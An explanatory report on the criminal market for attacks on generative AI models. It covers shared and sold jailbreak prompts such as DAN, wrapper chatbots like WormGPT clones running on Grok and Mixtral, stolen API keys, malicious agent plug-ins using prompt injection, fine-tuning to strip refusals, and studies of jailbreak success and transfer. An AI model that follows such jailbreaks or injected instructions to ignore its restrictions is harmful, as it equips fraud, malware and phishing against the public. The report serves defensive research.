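# The underground trade in attacks on generative AI models, and how the spread of attack methods shortens the time defenders have

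## What is traded, where it circulates and how a defender's time is measured

A generative AI model produces text, code, images or other content on request. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and write their replies piece by piece. The companies that develop these models try to keep people from using them for serious harm. Some people look for ways past the limits out of curiosity or for research, and others do so to sell what they find. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its limits. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched a large archive of cybercrime forums and found that talk of jailbreaks and of resold OpenAI credit picked up a few months after the first burst of AI discussion that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.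 The trade has since widened to include stolen accounts, altered models and attacks on the software around a model.

### How a developer protects a model

After initial training, largely on text from the internet, a model will continue almost any text it is given, including instructions for something dangerous. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better, until it refuses many harmful requests. This refusal training limits the model's output but leaves much of the underlying ability intact. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI that attackers can try to re-enable the harmful abilities.

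Other layers of protection surround the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Staff and software also monitor how customers use the service and close accounts that break the rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists detection, monitoring and enforcement alongside model training. "Safeguards" refers to all of this.

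The outer layers can make a difference. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026), Meta AI blocks harmful requests before the model can respond, a blunt but effective method. The auditors also found ChatGPT's app safer than its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. They could not tell why, because the app and API tests used different models.

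All this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism-research journal from West Point, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's own chatbot or API. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and alter it, so the developer has no account to watch or ban. CTC Sentinel reports that "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models modified to remove their refusals, have almost no guardrails.

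Closed models can be jailbroken too, but it takes longer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported success against every frontier model tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. These figures date from December 2025 and will have changed since, but they show that safeguards mainly delay attackers. A market matters because one person can spend the seven hours and then sell the result to buyers who would never have done the work themselves.

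### Five kinds of goods

Very little of what criminals trade is new AI. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a 2026 review by the security company ReliaQuest, found that most forum users want to get more out of existing models, because models they build themselves cost too much and work badly. The goods fall into five kinds: jailbreak methods, uncensored models and wrappers, stolen access, exploits for AI software, and malicious plug-ins for agents.

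A jailbreak method may be a paragraph that the buyer pastes into a chatbot, or it may be a procedure with many steps. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes users who disguise their wording, retry after a refusal and run the same request past several models. A universal jailbreak is worth more to a buyer because it unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of a single answer. Hughes and colleagues found that, since late 2024, forum members have complained that methods for the mainstream chatbots are hard to find and usually work for only a week or a few days.

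Some buyers tire of this and turn to an uncensored model, meaning an open-weight model with little or no refusal training, or with that training removed. ReliaQuest found whole threads that rank such models, and users who accept weaker output in return for a model that behaves predictably and runs on their own machine. A wrapper can look much the same to a customer, but it is a service that passes requests to someone else's model with added instructions and sells that model as its own. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found this to be the usual arrangement behind chatbots that criminals advertise as their own creations. An uncensored model on a buyer's disk keeps working after the developer of another model closes the jailbreak or account that a wrapper depends on.

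An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid model at the key owner's expense, so anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money. LLMjacking is the use or resale of access to a language model through stolen keys or accounts. Price attracts buyers, as do looser restrictions. Developers give vetted security teams more freedom for defensive work, and ReliaQuest saw a seller offer such accounts at $140, later at up to $600, though it could not confirm that the seller had them. The evidence that stolen keys are used in attacks is stronger, because a developer can observe how its own models are used. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen keys to keep up a campaign against several victims.

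Models also depend on ordinary software, such as the servers that run them and the tools that connect them to a company's files. NIST observes that AI is software and inherits many of the weaknesses of the usual software supply chain. An exploit is working code or a procedure that turns a software flaw into an attack, and it can work without manipulating the model through prompts. An intruder who takes over a machine running this software may find API keys on it and can then sell them.

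The newest goods in this trade exploit agents. In an agent, software carries out what the model writes, such as a command to open a file, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. Plug-ins give the agent more tools. A malicious plug-in may contain hostile code. It may also use prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that a model reads make it act against its user or operator. Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST explains, and has no separate place for text that it should read but not obey. Stevens points out that even a tool's description can carry such instructions. An agent with access to passwords and a command line may then carry out those instructions.

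### Attacks on AI and crimes that use it

Many criminals use AI without attacking it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia, with some messages coming from people using ChatGPT and others from an automated chatbot. Deepfake software, which ReliaQuest saw on sale for $800, is also used to deceive people rather than to attack a model. Such work often needs no jailbreak, because a criminal's request for a friendly message or a routine script looks like anyone else's. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about experienced coders on the forums, who mostly use chatbots in place of web searches.

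A jailbreak can be both an attack on a model and a way to use that model against other people. NIST lists four aims of attackers on generative AI: making a system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, extracting private information, and "misuse enablement", which means getting round the restrictions on what the system will produce. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a phishing email attacks the model's safeguards, but the person fooled by the email loses the money.

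Some recent malware also needs access to a commercial model, because it sends the model requests while running. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that this will become common, since the model's developer can disable the malware by revoking its API key.

### From 4chan to the closed forums

In 2026, Open Measures, a service that searches online platforms for threats, published research by Ryan Aliapoulios on where jailbreakers gather. He described a niche hobby that had grown into an ecosystem in which different platforms serve different purposes. In his account, as reported in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people find out about the techniques on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and develop methods together on Discord, where groups run their own chat rooms. They sell on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, and promote on X,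 where posts often link to Discord and other places where people work on new techniques. Aliapoulios called his reading of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one", and his account includes no figures for how many methods move from one platform to another.

Other observers support parts of this account. ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, from June 2026, quotes a member of Exploit, a criminal forum, who said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots. But on ReHub, another criminal forum, ZeroFox saw a Russian-speaking user post a complete jailbreak file with explanations and a demonstration, which puts development and distribution in a single thread. Stevens also found jailbreak activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and in direct messages.

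Sellers on closed criminal forums can build a reputation that a stranger on Telegram lacks. Administrators decide who gets in, and members can look up how a seller has behaved. Sophos' *AI in the Underground* describes one member who launched a marketplace for stolen company data in March 2026, after making over 400 posts and receiving more than 600 positive reactions in the previous four years.

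Only part of this activity takes place on the dark web, meaning sites that can be reached only through anonymity networks such as Tor, though people often use the term for all of it. Hughes and colleagues distinguish dark web forums from "underground forums", which are on the public internet. 4chan, Discord, Telegram, X and GitHub are also outside the dark web, so a company that monitors only the dark web will miss the places where many methods begin. Jailbreakers also have less reason to hide than sellers of stolen cards do, because breaking a chatbot's usage policy can be legal, as IT Brew notes.

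### What outsiders can see

Sellers sometimes lie about what they offer. The operator of a service named Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what he said was an uncensored model running on local machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined the service and found strong signs that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. Few offers get that kind of scrutiny. Sophos did not validate the claims behind the "AI-led" tools it listed, and ZeroFox warns that it cannot always verify its information independently.

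Researchers also see only the forums they can enter, so they can't count posts in a private Discord group they haven't joined. Hughes and colleagues had a very large collection of posts but say it represents one particular demographic of cybercrime communities. People with a working method may also prefer to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues grant this, but they argue that anyone who could demonstrate real gains would win customers and status by doing so, and they found little sign of people doing this.

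Security companies gain from alarm. Bitsight, Cisco, ReliaQuest, Sophos, Trend Micro (where Ciancaglini and Sancho work) and ZeroFox all sell protection, and Hughes and colleagues write that the industry has clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. This incentive doesn't make their findings false, but findings that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight. One example is ReliaQuest's conclusion that developers' safeguards, though imperfect, push criminals towards weaker models. Hughes and colleagues, who describe their own paper as critical, reached a similar view, somewhat to their surprise.

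Cisco Talos, Cisco's research group, found instead that most of the actors it studied had persuaded models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Differences between the samples may explain much of this disagreement. Talos studied artefacts left by active attackers, so it saw people who had had some success, while many of the complaints on forums come from people who had not.

### The defender's clock

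How much harm a method does depends partly on the order of five events and the time between them: someone finds the method, shares it or sells it, the defender learns of it, and the defender puts a defence in place. The defender is whoever can block the method. For a jailbreak this is the model's developer, for a stolen key it is the owner, and for flawed software it is the maker and then every user.

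The events need not come in that order. If the finder posts a jailbreak openly on X, attackers and the developer may read it on the same day, and nobody may ever sell it. Free sharing can also come last. Hughes and colleagues note that makers of ordinary cybercrime scripts sell them first and give them away once the scripts have become much less effective. An honest finder may instead tell the developer first and publish after an agreed time, which is called coordinated disclosure. For jailbreaks this often fails at the reporting step, because outsiders frequently have no way to report one, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

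Two lengths of time matter most. The defender's window is the time from when the defender learns of an attack method to when attackers use it widely. Exposure is the time during which attackers have a working method and no defence against it is in place.

$$\text{window} = t_{\text{wide use}} - t_{\text{known to defender}}$$

$$\text{exposure} = t_{\text{defence in place}} - t_{\text{first attacker has it}}$$

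No single event marks wide use, so anyone who wants to measure a window has to choose a threshold, such as a certain number of accounts. The window is negative when the defender hears of a method only after it has spread. Here is an invented case, in which the finder intends misuse from the start:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A user finds a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards |
| 3 | He shares it with a private Discord group |
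| 9 | A member of the group sells it on Telegram |
| 11 | The developer's staff notice the pattern in their logs |
| 16 | Several hundred accounts use it, which the developer counts as wide use |
| 20 | An updated safety classifier blocks it |

The window is five days, from day 11 to day 16. The developer needed nine days to build the defence, so it was finished four days after wide use began. Exposure lasted twenty days, and the developer did not know about the prompt for the first eleven. If someone in the Discord group had reported the prompt on day 3, the same nine days of work would have ended on day 12, before wide use began. The window would have grown to thirteen days and exposure would have fallen to twelve.

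Outsiders rarely learn when day 0 was. They see the advert, and later perhaps complaints from buyers whose prompt has stopped working, so an estimate of exposure that starts from the first advert is usually too short.

When exposure ends depends on what is traded. The owner of a stolen key can revoke it within minutes of learning about the theft. A software maker can publish a fix, but each machine stays open to attack until its operator installs it. Exposure to an uncensored model never ends, because nobody can recall the copies. Hughes and colleagues saw forum members turn to well-established jailbreaks for offline models that will receive no updates. The researchers describe those models as slower and generally far less useful than the mainstream ones.

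## Jailbreak prompts: from free posts to a paid product

People began posting jailbreak prompts soon after ChatGPT's release, mostly for free. The best-known family, called DAN (short for "do anything now"), asked the chatbot to play a character who had no rules. Users copied it, changed it and argued in the comments about whether it still worked. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Reddit group devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

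### The first year of free sharing

Shen and colleagues gathered prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit groups, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They looked for tags such as "Jailbreak" that users had put on their posts, extracted the prompts and checked them by hand. Of the 15,140 prompts they collected from December 2022 to December 2023, 1,405 were jailbreaks. To check the labels, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

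The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one, so the researchers infer that amateurs did most of the sharing. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. One Discord user worked on 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly carried them over from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to newer models.

*Do Anything Now* also counts 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. A program grouped the prompts by how many single-character edits it would take to turn one into another. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters circulated for 42 days on average, while the larger ones circulated for 208 days and reached seven sources. Shen and colleagues suspect that effectiveness explains the difference, since users share and adapt prompts that work and soon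 forget the rest.

New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. From September 2023 the websites supplied about three quarters of the jailbreaks, and some users there had begun to package a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service.

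### How well the prompts worked, and for how long

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of eleven large clusters, 55 in all. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. If the question was how to build a botnet, for instance, an explanation of what a botnet is counted as a failure.

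The jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5. That figure overstates their effect, because the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. The 13 topics included some that it readily discussed, such as political lobbying and financial advice. The effect is clearer for topics that it normally refused. With a jailbreak, the success rate rose from 8.7% to 64% for malware and from 0.7% to 63.2% for fraud.

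The researchers then ran the same prompts on two later versions of the model:

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version made almost no difference to how well the jailbreaks worked. On the November version, a typical jailbreak worked less well than asking without one, and the model refused even to work out 1 + 1 when the sum came with one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves, whatever question came with them.

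That safeguard was sensitive to wording. Automated rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and needed fewer than ten tries on average to improve on the original prompt. Three jailbreaks from the smaller clusters still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

*Do Anything Now* reports that one highly effective jailbreak prompt stayed online for more than 240 days. The paper is often cited as evidence that the prompt worked for that whole time, but its tests don't establish this. They do show that many jailbreaks still worked after at least one update. That would be a long time by current standards, since Hughes and colleagues found forum users complaining that methods now last a week or a few days.

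More recent tests of prompts from online communities found much lower success rates. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts between January and May 2025, with Discord again the largest source. They tried 71 variations of each prompt on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 2% of attempts produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

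The drop from 68.5% to 2% exaggerates the change. The 2023 tests used prompts from the most successful families, while Gasmi and colleagues tested everything that passed their filters, and some of their variations may have spoiled prompts that worked. They also put 45% of answers in a middle category that included partial compliance. In their preprint, they report 126,414 planned tests, although 198 × 71 × 9 = 126,522. They ran 199,368 tests and attribute the higher number to retries after technical failures.

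Still, other sources agree about the direction. In its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026), Check Point Research calls copy-paste jailbreaks "increasingly ineffective" and says attackers are turning to the configuration files of AI agents. Check Point sells security products, so it has some reason to stress a new threat, but less reason to play down an old one. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that assistants had become less likely to give toxic answers, while users' jailbreak attempts had not grown more complex and were not much more complex than normal conversation. In 2023 the prompts had been getting longer, but Shen and colleagues found no reliable link between length and success.

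Skilled testers can still jailbreak frontier models, as Davies reported, but finding a method now takes much more work than copying a paragraph from Reddit.

### Why a jailbreak spreads more easily than an exploit

An ordinary software exploit may work only against certain versions of a program, so an attacker who downloads one still has to find a machine running the right version and a way to reach it. If the code fails, the attacker needs to know enough programming to find out why.

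A jailbreak prompt is plain text, so users can share it anywhere they can post words, or even as a screenshot. One dataset in *Do Anything Now* contains 50 ordinary prompts that researchers had recovered from images on Twitter and Reddit. Anyone can try a jailbreak on a chatbot in a browser and see the result within seconds. They don't need to understand why it works, which helps to explain how hundreds of people who posted only once could take part.

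Anyone who can write can also change a prompt. Rewording made the 2023 prompts partly effective again, because a safeguard that detects a particular wording leaves the model's underlying weakness in place. By contrast, rewriting a software exploit usually achieves nothing once the software maker has repaired the flaw. Software can also do the work of changing prompts. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with different kinds of expertise wrote jailbreaks, and presented a prototype that generated them automatically.

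Jailbreaks in English also often carry over to South Asian languages. *IndicJR* (2026) tested this and found average success rates from about 59% in Nepali and Odia to about 70% in Urdu and Hindi. The rates varied a great deal between models, and commercial models were generally harder to break than open-weight ones.

Jailbreaks are less reliable than most exploits, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Users can try again, but repeated attempts take time and give the developer more chances to notice. Many current methods also involve several steps and require some judgement. A tutorial can explain such a method, but reading one is more work than pasting a prompt, and some people would rather buy the result.

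### How often a jailbreak works on another model

A jailbreak is worth more if it works on several models. Researchers call this transfer, and they measure it by testing whether a prompt that succeeded on one model also works on another.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest test that found attacks transferring well between models, a public contest in March and April 2025. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts. The organisers then tried attacks meant for one model on the others. Attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared many weaknesses. A single reusable attack succeeded on 58%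 of the tested behaviours with one of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% with models from Cohere and Meta.

The contest covered prompt injection as well as direct requests in a chat, so its results don't apply only to jailbreaks. Contests also attract people who look for attacks that work widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later competition, warns that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may inflate measured transfer between models. This is a problem for a study of the models themselves, but it matters less for a study of the trade, because people who trade jailbreaks can adapt them in the same way.

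Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) avoided that problem in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* by using a fixed set of prompts. They collected ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak attempts from each of 20 open-weight models, then compared every pair of models. Transfer was inconsistent, but two things helped to predict it: how strongly the jailbreak worked on the first model, and how similar the two models were. They judged similarity by which harmless prompts each model represented internally as close to one another. Among very similar models, strong jailbreaks always transferred well. Making one model more like another increased transfer, so similarity seems to be a cause of it.

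Two models can differ in their weaknesses even when their developer follows the same recipe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 150 small models. The initial training of a model, or pretraining, starts from random values and takes its text in a random order. Chang and colleagues took models whose pretraining differed only in this randomness, gave them the same safety training and ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each. They then calculated how closely any two models agreed about which prompts worked, where a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

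| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run changed the pattern of weaknesses far more than different data did. The researchers also compared 91 attack templates, which are reusable texts that a person can wrap around many requests. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but only 27% of pairs with separate runs.

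Strong jailbreaks carried over quite well even though their ranking changed, and a prompt doesn't have to be the best one to be useful. Chang and colleagues also took the tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on a second model, trained separately on the same data. These prompts worked only about 7% less often on the second model.

These models had about a billion parameters and no outer safeguards such as classifiers, so the percentages may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude. Gasmi and colleagues tested commercial models and report limited transfer. The studies suggest that a strong jailbreak may also work on a second model, especially a related or weaker one, but that nobody can rely on this without testing it. A seller who promises access to several models, or to the newest one, therefore has to keep testing.

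### The seller called Trim

In 2026 a user who calls himself Trim on a Russian-language cybercrime forum went from giving away jailbreak advice to promoting a product within a few months. Maor (2026) uses Trim's forum posts to describe this change in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*. Maor heads threat intelligence at Cato Networks, a company that sells network security.

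Trim's first post was a tutorial on getting Anthropic's Claude Opus to write malware. It described six methods and suggested other models for cases where Claude still refused, including an uncensored model run on a server rented for $3 an hour. It also pointed readers to a Telegram reseller who sold Claude API keys for $4. Trim, who had nothing to sell at that point, said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust by offering something useful.

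Maor dates the tutorial to 13 March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, which reports on his research, gives 31 March. Both date the product to 21 June. Maor describes the gap as nearly three months, which fits 31 March (82 days) better than 13 March (100 days), so someone at Cato may have swapped the digits.

The product, AI Pentest Checker, scans websites for security flaws. "Pentest" is short for penetration test, in which a security specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the flaws before a criminal does. Criminals can use the same software to find flaws to exploit. Trim wrote that the product combined fourteen scanning tools with two AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the most serious flaws, under a system prompt that he said came from a leaked Claude Fable 5 configuration, and GLM-5, an open-weight model,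 wrote reports on how to exploit them. A full scan was supposed to take less than ten minutes.

Maor documents well what Trim posted but gives much weaker evidence that any of it worked. He reports no test of the six methods, the key or the scanner. Another forum member replied in technical detail and confirmed the methods, but both users are anonymous. No published measurement supports Trim's statement that one method works "in 90% of cases". The ten-minute scan and the leaked configuration are also Trim's claims, though Maor repeats some of them as fact.

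The $4 key is an example of how such claims come to be stated as fact. In Maor's description of the tutorial, Trim tells readers where they can buy one. In his conclusions, Maor writes that Trim bought a $4 key and built the product on it. Infosecurity Magazine reports the purchase as Trim's own claim. Neither Maor nor the magazine establishes how much use the key allowed, whose account it charged or whether the scanner still depended on it in June. A key's low price is also a poor guide to the cost of running a service, which has to pay for or steal every request its customers make.

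Maor's description of the platform as "commercially deployed" goes further than his evidence. Trim was offering the first fifty testers free access and looking for partners to help him make money from the platform, and Maor mentions no paying customer. It is also hard to tell how much the jailbreak contributes, because several of the fourteen scanners are free, open-source programs that security professionals already use and that can find many common flaws without Claude.

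Trim's case shows that a seller can build a reputation by giving away jailbreak advice and then promote a product to the same audience. Maor also calls Trim's path a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is starting to follow, but one seller's case is not enough to support that claim. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) provides some evidence of wider demand, as it found offers of jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on Telegram. However, offers are easy to post and are weak evidence of how many people buy.

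### What buyers pay for

Sellers of jailbreak prompts compete with free copies, including those their own customers make. They can keep charging only if they provide something beyond the text of the prompt.

The most obvious explanation for why people pay for jailbreaks is upkeep. Suppose that a jailbreak lasts a week. Someone who wants three months of steady use will need about thirteen, and each time one stops working, they have to notice, find a replacement and test it. A seller can do this work once for all his customers, so if he has a hundred, each pays for a hundredth of it. This suits people who want results and have no interest in jailbreaking itself. Some buyers hire people with the skill directly, and Sophos found recruiters on underground forums advertising for prompt engineers.

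Maor's account contains no example of Trim repairing his product after a fix, so it is unclear whether he could do this. His tutorial dealt with the same problem with less effort, by listing other models to fall back on. A product that uses two models from different developers also has some protection if one developer closes an account or blocks a method, but only if the second model can do the first one's work.

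Some sellers also offer convenience. AI Pentest Checker promised a finished PDF report, so its user would never have to write a prompt. Other sellers have copied the look of ordinary software subscriptions. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot for criminals that appears in Google's search results and has a public page with five price levels and a cryptocurrency checkout. Researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, so its customers never had to handle the jailbreak themselves.

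A jailbreak is also useless to someone who can't get an account or fears losing one. A seller who provides access along with the method takes over the cost and the risk of a ban, but the buyer faces a different risk. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), the operator of one discounted Claude service could read every prompt its customers sent, so a criminal who used it would be giving a stranger a written record of the crime.

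Even a diligent seller of jailbreaks cannot stop the model's developer from patching them, and competitors use this in their advertising. In August 2026 a seller on the Exploit forum offered an uncensored chatbot for $35 to $75 a month as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that Sophos could not verify the seller's claim to have his own model, and suspected with low confidence that he had built the service on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Sophos still judged that the service looked more stable than a jailbreak, since no outside developer could patch it.

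## WormGPT and the chatbots sold as criminal models

On 28 June 2023 a user of a popular hacking forum began advertising WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that supposedly had none of ChatGPT's limits. *WormGPT* (2026), a history by the threat intelligence vendor SOCRadar, describes a forum thread in which the developer told a prospective buyer that he had started from GPT-J, a free open-weight model from 2021, and trained it further on data focused on malware. He also said users found WormGPT better than GPT-3.5 at handling errors, which would be surprising for a chatbot built on such an old model.

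A WormGPT subscription cost roughly €60 to €100 a month, and a private version cost several thousand euros. More than a hundred news outlets covered it. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, the journalist Brian Krebs identified the developer. The developer closed WormGPT on 8 August, six weeks after its launch. A day later, another seller advertised Evil-GPT as the best alternative, for $10.

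WormGPT's earnings are uncertain. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, found two cryptocurrency addresses it used, which received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September. They say the amounts fitted the selling prices, but 57 of the payments, made in Ether, totalled only $1,542, or about $27 each, much less than a month's subscription. The period they counted also runs five weeks past WormGPT's announced closure. Lin and colleagues themselves paid for access and never received it, and other buyers reported the same, so part of the income may have come from people who got nothing.

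### Fourteen services and 198 free chatbots

Lin and colleagues studied the market for what they call "Mallas", malicious applications built on large language models, which included WormGPT. They used 145 search terms to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. After GPT-4 sorted the listings and the researchers checked the results by hand, 25 listings remained, advertising 14 services.

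The study's total of 212 Mallas is much larger because it includes 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people publish their own chatbots. The researchers searched these sites by keyword and kept the chatbots whose descriptions or prompts a classifier had flagged as "not safe for work". They then asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, making each request three times, and counted it as a Malla if at least one of the three answers was usable. This is a low bar, because 174 of the 198 ran on GPT-3.5, which Shen and colleagues had found sometimes answered such requests without a jailbreak. Some of the 198 may therefore have been ordinary chatbots with a provocative description.

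The researchers tried to obtain the 14 commercial services by asking each seller for a free sample and paying if they had to. They obtained nine. One seller grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them, and the sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing.

None of the nine services used a new model. Lin and colleagues read the source code where they had it and watched the network traffic of services that ran on websites. For three services, they also trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models to identify which model had written an answer. It was right about 87% of the time in tests. It could only choose among those six models, but its choices agreed with the other evidence.

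The services followed two main designs. Some sellers passed requests to a commercial model together with a jailbreak. EscapeGPT did this with a jailbreak very similar to one on a public website. Other sellers used a model that refused little or nothing and so needed no jailbreak. *Malla* calls all such models uncensored, including Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two older models available only through OpenAI's API. The services built on those two were also wrappers around a commercial model. BadGPT fits neither design, since it appears to have charged $120 a month for GPT-3.5 without a jailbreak.

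To compare quality, the researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' own adverts and put each to every service three times. Code passed if it compiled and escaped detection by VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus programs. An email passed if it was easy to read and got through a spam filter. The table gives the share of all answers that passed for seven of the services:

| Service | Price | Model behind it | Code that passed | Emails that passed |
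|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% | 0% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% | 25% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Altered open-weight Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |

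The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts and cost ten tokens of a forum's own currency. Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. WolfGPT did best on emails partly because its emails were short and had fewer of the words that trigger spam filters.

Code that compiles may still be useless to an attacker. The researchers asked the services for exploits for two known flaws in VICIdial, which is open-source software, and set up a vulnerable copy to attack. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five of them contained the right type of attack, and many just printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. The services did a little better on a training site with deliberately simple flaws, where seven of 39 programs supplied a working attack.

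The phishing was also less convincing than what criminals already had. In an online study, 83 people judged emails and websites without seeing the sender's address or the web address. They recognised 78% of the Malla emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The figures for websites were 73% and 58%. The participants knew they were looking for phishing and wrongly suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, but this affected both kinds of phishing alike. All these results come from 2023 models, and a service built on a current model would probably do much better.

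### Grok and Mixtral under the WormGPT name

The original WormGPT lasted six weeks, but sellers kept using its name. SOCRadar found adverts for a "WormGPT 3.0" through 2024 and into 2025. It also found two public websites that sold access under the name and had no verifiable link to the original developer.

Cato Networks, where Maor works, examined two such products from BreachForums, a criminal forum. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* reports that a user called xzin0vich posted one in October 2024 and another called keanu posted the other in February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram.

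Cato's researchers jailbroke the two chatbots to extract their system prompts. Keanu's product sent requests to Grok with instructions to ignore its restrictions. Information Security Buzz reports that keanu later added wording to prevent extraction, but the researchers extracted the prompt again. Xzin0vich's product ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. According to CyberScoop, its system prompt instructed it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would. The system prompt is better evidence of the underlying model than the chatbot's own statements, since models often misidentify themselves and xzin0vich had no reason to mention a model he was not using.

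Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato, told The Record that the products did not depend on a vulnerability in either model. He said that xAI could in theory look for such system prompts and revoke the API keys used to send them, but that sellers would then adapt. A service that runs on stolen keys can also replace a revoked key at little cost. Mistral could not cut off access this way because its model was open-weight.

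### How people remove refusals from an open-weight model

Refusal training changes the same parameters that hold everything else a model has learned, so anyone who has the parameters can change them again. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study with the same lead author as *Malla*, describes several ways people do this.

One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new examples. These may contain harmful answers, or they may be ordinary examples with every refusal removed, so that the model learns to answer whatever it is asked. Some methods change only a small part of the model, which makes fine-tuning much cheaper than the original training.

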